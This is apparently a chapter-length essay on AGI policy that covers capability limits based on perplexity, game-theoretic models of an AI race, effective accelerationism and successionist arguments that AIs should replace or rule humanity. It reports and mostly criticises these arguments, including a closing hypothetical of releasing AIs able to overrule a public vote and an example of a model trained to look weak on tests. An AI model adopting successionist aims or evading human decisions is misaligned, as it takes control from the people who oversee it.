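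Larsen and colleagues give a simple example of gaming. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear very weak. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

Comparisons can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 16. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 16. If it is two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity is 4, although the model predicts the word equally well. Anthropic's models would therefore seem closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per character on a shared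 set of texts would largely solve this.

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is more serious. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as a first step, but they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably help build more capable ones without any developer crossing the limit.

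## The argument for getting there before a rival

Some people want their own country or company to build superintelligence quickly because they think a rival will build it otherwise. They may have no interest in living for centuries or settling the stars, and some of them would prefer that nobody built it at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI soon.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
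3. It matters a great deal who that is.
4. Racing makes our side more likely to be first, and does not raise the danger so much that it outweighs the benefit.

The rival can be another company or another country. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that disputes the argument, lists the usual rivals as DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and, above all, China.

When American officials talk about a rival in AI, they usually mean China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan of July 2025, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies use the argument too. OpenAI has opposed some copyright rules, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China, and in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg,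 who runs Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI before authoritarian states do. Aschenbrenner made the case most forcefully in *Situational Awareness*, writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask whether racing would serve even the winner's interests. For much of the paper they grant that AGI is near and would bring a decisive advantage, but they still conclude that no country should race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider relations between the great powers and warn that a country that races could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of what it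 builds. The papers share two authors, so they amount to a single line of criticism.

### What the winner would gain

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. AGI might give a country this advantage by automating most work, including research. Millions of copies of the AGI could then speed up the economy and the development of weapons until no other country could resist.

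But being first may not be enough, because the advantage may depend on how far ahead the leader is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering the levels of AI capability. A country with level 30 might dominate one with level 15 but not one with level 29. If no single step is decisive, a country that arrives slightly early gains only a slight edge. It would also have to turn its AI into military power, which takes factories and large numbers of weapons such as drones. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

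Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon contends that even AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. He reasons that the defender could use decoys and vary its plans at random, and that the attacker could never test a disarming strike in advance. Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them.

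The third premise is easier to accept. Rendall and colleagues think it is reasonable to fear that a totalitarian state with a decisive advantage might never lose it. They add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. And who wins matters only if the winner stays in control of its AI.

### Whether racing raises the danger

Supporters of racing often admit that AGI is dangerous. Some argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing AI down would slow their work too. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to spend more time on safety when it matters most.

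Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous, and the result is of little use to a developer who would lose too much by stopping. Other dangers would remain even if researchers learned to make AI do what its owner wanted. The owner could misuse it, or competition could push people to hand over more and more power to machines. Societies deal with such problems through laws, institutions and treaties, which take time to establish however good the AI is.

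There is some evidence that competition already erodes caution. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if others did. He also found that companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held one back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change.

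Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, makes the opposite case in the collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when no government can tell how far its rivals have got. Her reasoning starts from the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself and others, unsure of its purpose, assume the worst and arm as well. AI makes this worse because nobody can count it from a satellite, as they can missiles. Kreps compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that reaching AGI sooner would shorten the uncertain period and leave fewer chances for a fatal mistake.

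She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate crises, for example to see how a blockade would look to the other side or whether sanctions would backfire. Rivals that used similar simulations might agree on the likely consequences of a move even if they still distrusted each other.

Kreps's argument depends on two assumptions that don't fit an actual race well. One is that governments and companies will reveal enough about their progress, such as test results and the scale of their training runs, for others to follow it. Racing gives them a reason to hide this information, and Kreps concedes that a state that discloses its progress while its rival does not may end up at a disadvantage. The other assumption is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Cutting 30 years of uncertainty to 15 might well prevent a war. But if AGI is only two or three years away, as many now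 expect, hurrying removes only a few months of uncertainty and gives safety researchers that much less time. Governments could get much of the benefit she describes by publishing more about their progress, without speeding up development.

### A game between two states

Whether a state should race also depends on what its rival will do. Suppose two evenly matched states each choose between racing and restraint. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −20. If both hold back, each gets 40. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is also worth 40 on average. But if either races, a catastrophe worth −100 to both occurs with probability p.

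A state that races against a restrained rival gets 100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, or 100 − 200p. Working out the other cases in the same way gives the first state's payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 40 | −20 − 80p |
| We race | 100 − 200p | 40 − 140p |

If the rival races, we should race too. The risk of catastrophe is then p whether or not we race, and if there is no catastrophe, our average payoff is 40 if we race and −20 if we don't. Racing therefore raises our expected payoff by 60 × (1 − p), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain.

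If the rival holds back, the risk matters because we can avoid it by holding back too. Racing is then better only if 100 − 200p is more than 40, that is, if p is below 30%.

Below that level, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. At a risk of 10%, each side expects a payoff of 26 if both race and 40 if neither does. A state that breaks a treaty while its rival complies expects 80, or 40 more than if it had complied too. To deter cheating, the penalty must therefore exceed 40, or 80 if inspectors catch only half of all cheats.

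If the risk is above 30%, joint restraint is stable, because neither side gains by breaking it. But a race is stable too, since neither side wants to be the only one to stop. At a risk of 40%, the two states can remain in a race worth −16 to each even though an outcome worth 40 is available. To leave the race they need trust, because a state should hold back only if it is sure enough that its rival will too. It must be at least 80% sure at a risk of 35%, 64% at a risk of 40%, and 43% at a risk of 50%. Inspections help even without penalties, because they give each side grounds for confidence that the other is holding back.

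Both governments must also believe that the risk is high. If one government puts the risk at 5%, it will race, and the other's best response is then to race too, even if it puts the risk at 60%. Persuading a sceptical government can therefore matter as much as inspecting its data centres.

The 30% threshold depends on how bad the catastrophe is assumed to be. A value of −100 makes it only 80 points worse than losing the race, which is a small gap if the catastrophe is human extinction. If the value were −1,000, a side whose rival held back would do best to hold back too at any risk above about 5.5%.

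The advice to race if a rival is racing also has a weakness, because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose one racer creates a 10% risk and two create a 50% risk, because each cuts corners to beat the other. Joining the race is then worth −30 and staying out −28, so it is slightly better to let the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes others more likely to do so.

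In this game, safer technology can leave both sides worse off. Rendall and colleagues urge countries to share solutions to the alignment problem, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If both sides are already racing at a 40% risk, a technique that halves the risk raises each side's payoff from −16 to 12. But if the 40% risk had kept them from racing, the same technique makes cheating attractive, and each side's payoff falls from 40 to 12. Sharing safety research is therefore good for states that will race anyway, but states that have agreed to hold back may need to strengthen their agreement as the technology gets safer.

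Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same division between the two kinds of game in a more general model. Let A be the value of coming first and B of coming second, let x be the chance that a careful country still beats a racing one, and let c be the expected harm that racing does to both. Racing is always the better choice if

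(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If coming first is worth 120 more than coming second, and a country that races always beats a careful rival, the shared harm has to exceed 60 before restraint can be stable. If the careful country still wins 30% of the time, the harm needs to exceed only 24. Anything that makes racing less likely to succeed therefore makes an agreement easier to sustain.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly between racing and developing carefully, earning money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If careful development pays better in the meantime, each side can deter cheating by threatening to race from then on. The threat is strongest when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because a country that cheats then has many rounds of income to lose. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep if countries made it well before AGI was close.

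### Two models with opposite emphases

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that states could choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of pure self-interest. In their model, a state that pauses creates no danger, while a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Depending on the size of the lead, the value of the prize and the cost of catastrophe, the states end up in one of four situations:

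- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to.
- In "Safe Harmony", both pause whatever the other does.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The table gives the results of their formulas for two evenly matched states. It shows how large the loss from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, for a joint pause to be stable, and how large it must be for each state to pause even if its rival races.

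| Assumptions | Joint pause is stable | Each pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small lead usually decides the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome harder to predict | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, small lead usually decides | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A state gains less by sprinting if the sprint may fail or the prize is smaller, so both conditions favour restraint. On this scale, the catastrophe in the two-state game is a loss of only 0.67, so at a 15% risk the states would race in either model.

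Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see catastrophe as worse than they once did, which would move the world towards a stable pause. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, an American executive order and the safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. These show that people are worried, but not that any government considers a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The 15% figure is also uncertain because it comes from surveys of researchers that covered several kinds of disaster. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

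In a second, much bleaker model, from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter the racers. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 9 and succeeds 90% of the time, that the first to deploy takes the whole prize, and that each side loses 900 if it fails. The expected loss from failure is then 90 for each side, whichever one deploys. It therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with going second, and going first is better whenever the prize exceeds 10, since 0.9 × 10 covers the cost of 9.

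Yet deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds 110, enough to cover the expected loss as well. If the prize is between 10 and 110, each side rushes to deploy even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region. If the loss from failure is 9,000, it stretches from 10 to 1,010.

The two models disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that if a state waits, its rival will deploy at once with the same risk. This is the right-hand column of the two-state game, where the risk of catastrophe likewise does not affect the state's choice. Roussel and colleagues also include the left-hand column, where the rival might hold back and a state's own restraint can prevent the catastrophe. Tan's conclusion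 therefore holds for a state that is sure its rival will go ahead, but it does not show that two states must race if neither has committed to it yet.

Because of this difference, the models also have different implications for how a warning would affect the race. Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would slow the race only if it led to new rules that changed what the racers stood to gain or lose. In the two-state game, a disaster that convinced both governments that the risk was 40% instead of 20% would make joint restraint stable, although they would still have to trust each other.

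Tan also shows how good intentions can speed up a race. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 85%. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 900, deploying first seems to reduce the expected loss by 45, five times the cost of deployment. The developer would then deploy even an AGI with no economic value, to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. This motive grows stronger the more the developer fears a catastrophe. Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei's case for keeping Anthropic at the frontier and in Elon Musk's for founding xAI. Both men could be sincere, but at most one can be right that his company is the safer one.

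Tan's main remedies are to make the first mover pay for deploying an uncertified system and to share the prize. The ideal payment would be twice the cost of the catastrophe. Tan admits nobody could afford that, but smaller payments would still help. In the example above, the loser would have to get about 48% of the prize for neither side to have a reason to deploy too early. A promise to share that much would be hard to believe if the winner could dominate everyone else.

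### Whether China is racing

The choice between the two columns is partly a question of fact. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no real race to AGI. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading developers published their models' weights, which a country intent on winning would keep secret. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States has not always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

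This evidence is reassuring but limited, because a secret programme would leave few public traces. Chinese companies are also more ambitious than the government's statements suggest. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, backed by an investment of more than $53 billion. On balance the evidence suggests that China has not committed to a race, but an American sprint could change that.

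OpenAI and Anthropic can see that their competitors are moving fast, so each faces something close to Tan's race. But a government can slow all of its own companies at once, which no single company can do.

### How large the lead is

By the estimates given earlier, the American lead over China is about six months to a year. If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as in the earlier illustration of overhang, a six-month lead gives about 3.5 times as much effective computing power and a 12-month lead gives 12 times as much. Either is a real advantage, but it is probably more like being at level 30 against a rival at level 28 than against one at level 15.

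A short lead could matter much more if AI began to improve itself. Suppose that research speeds up tenfold once AI can do most of it, and that the leader reaches that point six months before its rival. By the time the rival gets there, the leader will have made five years of progress at the old pace. This is the strongest argument that a few months could be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that developers are also most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid progress, in which case no country would have the advantage.

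The leader must also keep rivals from getting its models. Security experts rate AI developers on a scale of one to five, where five means they could resist a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the companies were generally thought to be at two or three, and that reaching four or five would take more than a few months' work. A rival that steals the weights catches up at once if it has the chips and skill to use them. Rivals can also narrow the gap, legally or illegally, by training their own models on answers from the leader's models. If a country speeds up development without improving security, its spending may also advance its rival.

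Such a short lead also limits Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of it for safety. A government six months ahead would have to divide that time between making its AI safer and building up its advantage.

A larger lead would not necessarily calm the race either. Suppose that the winner takes all and that the leader would win nine times out of ten if both sides behaved alike. Under the first set of assumptions in the table, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once a catastrophe would be about as bad as victory would be good. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until a catastrophe would be 3.7 times as bad as victory would be good. A country that pulls far ahead may therefore become willing to slow down while its rival still has strong reason to hurry, or to try sabotage instead.

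## Effective accelerationism and the view that machines should succeed us

Most arguments for building AGI quickly appeal to benefits for people, such as longer lives, more descendants or victory over a rival. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeals to physics instead. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AIs to replace humanity. The two views often occur together, but a person can hold either without the other.

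### How e/acc began

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism". The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Jezos admits the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. But investors such as Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, soon took up the idea. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now runs Extropic, a company that designs energy-efficient computers.

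Accelerationism goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s, Land described capitalism as an intelligence that was assembling itself through humans and would eventually stop needing them. His later writing helped inspire the neoreactionaries, who want to replace liberal democracy with something closer to monarchy. E/acc's founders credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they are much more optimistic about where it leads.

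Andreessen published the movement's best-known text, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023. He lists Jezos and Land among his "patron saints", counts existential risk and the precautionary principle among the enemy's ideas, and calls the deaths that result from slowing AI "a form of murder". This is the argument that delay causes deaths, but Andreessen counts only the people who die waiting for AI, not those whom AI might kill. Despite Land's influence, he does not ask humanity to step aside, and he insists that the machines work for us.

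### The thermodynamic argument

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, try to derive the movement's aims from physics. (Bayeslord is the pseudonym of another founder.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives a flow of energy tends to arrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and turns it into waste heat.
2. Life is matter of this kind, and evolution favours the living things that are best at capturing energy and copying themselves.
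3. Intelligence helps living things find resources. Companies and markets are larger intelligences that do the same for a civilisation.
4. The universe therefore favours futures with more intelligence in them.
5. So people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of intelligence, in machines as well as in brains.

The online essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the first step as the core of effective accelerationism. That step comes from the physicist Jeremy England, whose results are narrower than the movement's argument requires.

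In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), England calculated the least entropy that something must produce when it copies itself. (Entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread out and become useless.) Suppose that a molecule copies itself at a rate g and that copies revert to their ingredients at a rate δ. Each copying must then produce entropy of at least

ln(g/δ)

in the units physicists use for single molecules. If copying is a million times as fast as reverting, the minimum is about 14 units. If it is a trillion times as fast, the minimum is about 28. Things that multiply quickly and last a long time must therefore waste some energy. But this is only a minimum, and wasting more energy does not make anything multiply faster, just as burning petrol in the driveway does not move a car.

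England's 2015 paper on "dissipative adaptation" comes closer to what Jezos and bayeslord want. It compares how likely matter driven by an outside force, such as light or shaking, is to end up in different arrangements. The odds depend partly on how much work the matter absorbs, which is the part e/acc uses. They also depend on how much energy each arrangement contains and how easily the matter can reach it, and either factor can outweigh the work absorbed. A wine glass may absorb energy from a singer's voice until it shatters, but the pieces then absorb hardly any. In 2021 England and his colleagues reported in *Science* that groups of small flapping robots tended to settle into the movements that jostled them least. Driven matter therefore sometimes comes to absorb more energy and sometimes less.

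The second and third steps stretch the physics further. An electric kettle gives off about a hundred times as much power as a human brain, and a desert rock turns sunlight into heat about as thoroughly as a leaf does. Money is not a form of energy, and using more electricity than a law firm does not make an aluminium smelter more intelligent. emptywheel's *Techbro Theories Of Everything*, a hostile blog post, points out that England's theory concerns energy, whereas Verdon writes of "energy and utility" as if physics covered both. It adds that phrases such as "the universe favors" are metaphors for equations, and conclusions drawn from the metaphor need not follow from the mathematics.

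Verdon's own company illustrates the problem with measuring progress by waste heat. By that measure, a chip that did the same calculations with a thousandth of the energy would be a step backwards. He could reply that cheaper computing leads people to do so much more of it that total energy use rises. This often happens, but it depends on how much more computing customers choose to do.

Thermodynamics does not determine how fast a change happens. At ordinary pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, yet it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Even if the universe did tend towards intelligence, we could not infer from the second law whether superintelligence should arrive in 2028 or 2128.

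The *Notes* use biology to argue for the benefits of speed. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress because it reduces variety. But selection works because failures die out while the rest of the population carries on. If a hundred companies each take a 1% risk of ruin, about one will fail and the others can learn from it. If each trial instead has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance that anybody survives all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

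### From what is to what ought to be

Even if the physics were right in every detail, it would not follow that people ought to help the process along. A reader made this point in a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The doctor could describe the nitrogen cycle correctly and still have no reason to let her die.

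It is also unclear why people should campaign for more intelligence if the universe already tends toward it. Campaigning is pointless if more intelligence is bound to come. If people can prevent it, then the "will of the universe" is only one possible outcome, and someone must explain why it is better than the others. Physics produced regulators and worried altruists as well as start-ups, so appealing to physics doesn't favor any of them.

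An e/acc supporter has two reasonable ways to respond. One is to treat the argument as practical advice, on the grounds that societies that embrace intelligence will outcompete those that resist it. It then becomes the argument for getting there before a rival, which loses its force if the rivals can agree to hold back. The other is to say that intelligence or consciousness is valuable in itself. This may be true, but the argument then rests on that value and no longer needs thermodynamics. Jezos and bayeslord lean this way when they write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They expect consciousness to spread to the stars in some other material.

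The best part of the *Notes* does not depend on physics. Jezos and bayeslord argue that no central authority can know enough about a changing economy to steer it well, that its rules rest on crude models, and that an error or corruption at the top spreads everywhere. Economists have made similar arguments against central planning for a century. These arguments are good reasons to distrust detailed regulation of ordinary software, but they are weaker when the risk is extinction, because markets rely on people correcting their mistakes after losses, which nobody could do after extinction.

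### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it usually does serious harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind and displace humans as the most capable beings on Earth.

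His alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. Its supporters judge each technology by whether it makes attack or defence easier. Better ventilation and faster vaccines protect people against natural and engineered diseases. Software with a mathematical proof of its security helps defenders more than hackers. D/acc is a form of differential development, with the added condition that protection should not require a powerful central authority.

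Buterin's condition becomes hard to meet when the dangerous technology is superintelligence. A system that can find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders, and ventilation will not stop an AI that takes control of its developer. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested making people who develop or deploy AI liable for the harm it does. If liability was not enough, he wanted a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need fresh approval every week from several international bodies, and would stop working without it. Verdon, by contrast, trusts competition. Someone who dislikes central control, as Buterin does, may still have to accept a great deal of it once they take the danger seriously.

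### What became of e/acc

E/acc supporters held more varied views than the movement's slogans suggested. The New Atlantis reports that Jezos and bayeslord both said repeatedly that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called it "reliability engineering" and complained about people who claimed otherwise. Some supporters shared Verdon's interest in life beyond biology, while others were company founders who mainly wanted fewer rules.

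Accelerationists who wanted fewer rules saw the "Tech Right" carry much of their programme into the second Trump administration, and that success probably helped end the movement. Writing "e/acc" in a profile had marked someone as a believer when AI was a distant promise, but by 2026 everyone agreed that AI mattered, and many people worried about their jobs. In November 2026 Altman, who had once taunted Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me", proposed common limits on how capable AI may become.

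The idea that intelligence need not stay human has lasted better than the label.

### From mind children to a bootloader

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described future machines as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988), giving successionism its central comparison. A decade later, in *Robot*, he wrote that these machines might quickly displace us from existence, that this did not much alarm him, and that people should "bow out" once they could no longer contribute. De Garis's Cosmism is another early form of successionism.

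Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, took up Moravec's theme and some of his words. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Sutton said in a 2023 talk that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". It also reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has dismissed efforts to protect humanity from AI as "speciesist", a term modelled on "racist" that means biased towards one's own species. Page called Elon Musk a speciesist in 2015, when Musk was defending the human side.

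Musk tweeted in August 2014 that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On October 5, 2026, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

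Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects some reactions to Musk's post. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, took him to mean that humanity was building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) took the milder view that Musk had recast an old warning as a possible success but was still concerned about safety. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, also read the post as calling this a good fate for humanity.

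The post leaves unclear what would happen to people. A bootloader normally stays on the disk after it has done its job, but it no longer controls the computer. Musk's interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on October 20, supports a reading in which humans survive without being in charge. In an edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he argues that people cannot keep control of something vastly more intelligent than them. He expects it to treat humans much as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He still thinks AI could destroy humanity, and he wants developers to give it a love of truth and enough curiosity to find humans worth preserving. But the interview came two weeks after the post had caused an outcry, so it is weaker evidence of what he meant when he wrote the post.

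### Inevitable, permissible and good

Successionists often move between three claims as though they were one:

- Succession is inevitable: machines will replace us or take control whatever we do.
- Succession is permissible: nobody would do wrong by letting it happen.
- Succession is good: the world would be better with the machines in our place.

The claims that machine succession is inevitable, that it would be good, and that it is permissible to bring about are independent. Every person now alive will die, but that does not make it permissible to kill them. Someone can also think machine successors would make a better world and still deny that anyone has the right to impose them.

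In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that succession is inevitable. He said that no single authority governs humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. The first step is true today, but states have limited some dangerous weapons without a world government, and two rivals can have good reason to hold back if they think the risk is high. The last step assumes that nobody keeps the machines under control, which is the point in dispute. The most intelligent humans do not generally rule the rest, although humans as a species do rule chimpanzees. Sutton's argument therefore gives reasons to expect succession if people do nothing to prevent it, but does not prove that they cannot prevent it.

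Many people who would rather machines did not take over still believe it is inevitable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity. He said this was not the outcome he preferred, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and it was better than everyone dying.

He described a handover of control, which leaves people alive and possibly very comfortable. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Amodei rejected the idea in late 2026, but Williams does not believe him, pointing to Amodei's writings and to statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Scott Alexander has written that the right thing to tell a godlike and perfectly benevolent superintelligence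 would be to arrange the universe as it sees fit. Few people would refuse the help of such a being, but it is difficult to know whether a given system fits that description.

Support for actual human extinction is probably rarer, but not negligible. Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because AIs will be morally superior. These are Critch's impressions, not survey results. Still, in September 2025 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Its organiser, Dan Faggella, told them that humanity carries the flame of consciousness and may not be its best carrier. According to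 Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

### The argument from happier minds

The moral case for succession usually starts from utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing in total, no matter whose it is:

1. Wellbeing matters equally in a brain and in a machine.
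2. AI minds could be happier than humans, and the same resources could support more of them.
3. Resources are limited, so humans take up room that AI minds could use better.
4. Therefore a world of AI minds would be better than a world of humans.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom have called such minds "super-beneficiaries". If humans would get 1 unit of wellbeing from all the resources within reach and AIs would get 1,000, the loss of humanity would be trivial by comparison, judged only by total wellbeing.

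But on the same numbers, removing humans gains very little. If people kept 0.01% of the resources and AIs had the rest, the total would be 999.9 instead of 1,000. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a division of this kind. A tiny share of a galactic economy could still make every human rich, so both sides could get nearly everything they want. The argument is therefore much stronger support for creating happy AIs than for replacing people.

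A strict utilitarian would still prefer 1,000 to 999.9, and this reasoning becomes more dangerous when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that permanent human control guarantees 1 unit, while releasing powerful AIs leads either to the 1,000-unit future or to nothing at all. Releasing them has the higher expected value whenever the risk of total extinction is below 99.9%. That threshold is even higher than the 97% in Bostrom's launch-or-never model, and it applies even if existing people gain nothing.

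The argument also assumes that the AIs are conscious. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander imagines an AI that kills everyone and fills the galaxy with paperclips. It has no experiences, makes no art and is curious only about what helps it make paperclips. By the utilitarian's standard, such a future is worth nothing. The astronomer Martin Rees accepts this condition. His interview on Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

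Jezos and bayeslord say we need not worry about unconscious superintelligences, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this, and machines already do many things differently from people. Even so, a utilitarian calculation that gives AIs a 1,000-fold advantage makes replacing humans look worthwhile if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the AIs are conscious and happy, provided that they are not miserable otherwise. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to distrust the method, at least for irreversible decisions.

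The comparison with children would fail if succession came by force, because parents do not usually expect their children to kill them. If the people of one country were much happier than their neighbours, killing the neighbours and settling their land might eventually raise total happiness, but hardly anyone would think that justified the killing. Utilitarians often reply that killing also harms people other than the victims, for example by causing fear among the survivors, but a complete succession would leave no human survivors. A utilitarian must therefore either accept the killing if it raises total happiness enough, or add a rule against it that does not come from counting wellbeing.

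Consent makes succession much easier to defend. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, lives a long and pleasant life, and leaves the world to conscious machines. No one is killed or robbed. People might still mourn the end of humanity, but it is hard to name anyone it wrongs.

This case is very unlikely to arise. Someone would have to ask more than eight billion people, and every one of them would have to agree. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that Blue Rose Research presented Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia to about 2,000 Americans, who did not find them desirable. Telling people that succession is inevitable also undermines their consent, because agreeing to something you believe you cannot prevent is closer to surrender.

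### Hendrycks and Torres

Hendrycks thinks that utilitarians in AI companies are more dangerous than accelerationists. Accelerationists sound callous, and a company may part with employees who speak too freely. Michael Druggan left xAI shortly after posting such views, and said he left because of his posts on AI philosophy. Utilitarians can argue their case openly because they sound compassionate. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge of society. A utilitarian employee who believed that this would deprive trillions of AIs of happiness might be tempted to release AIs able to overrule the vote.

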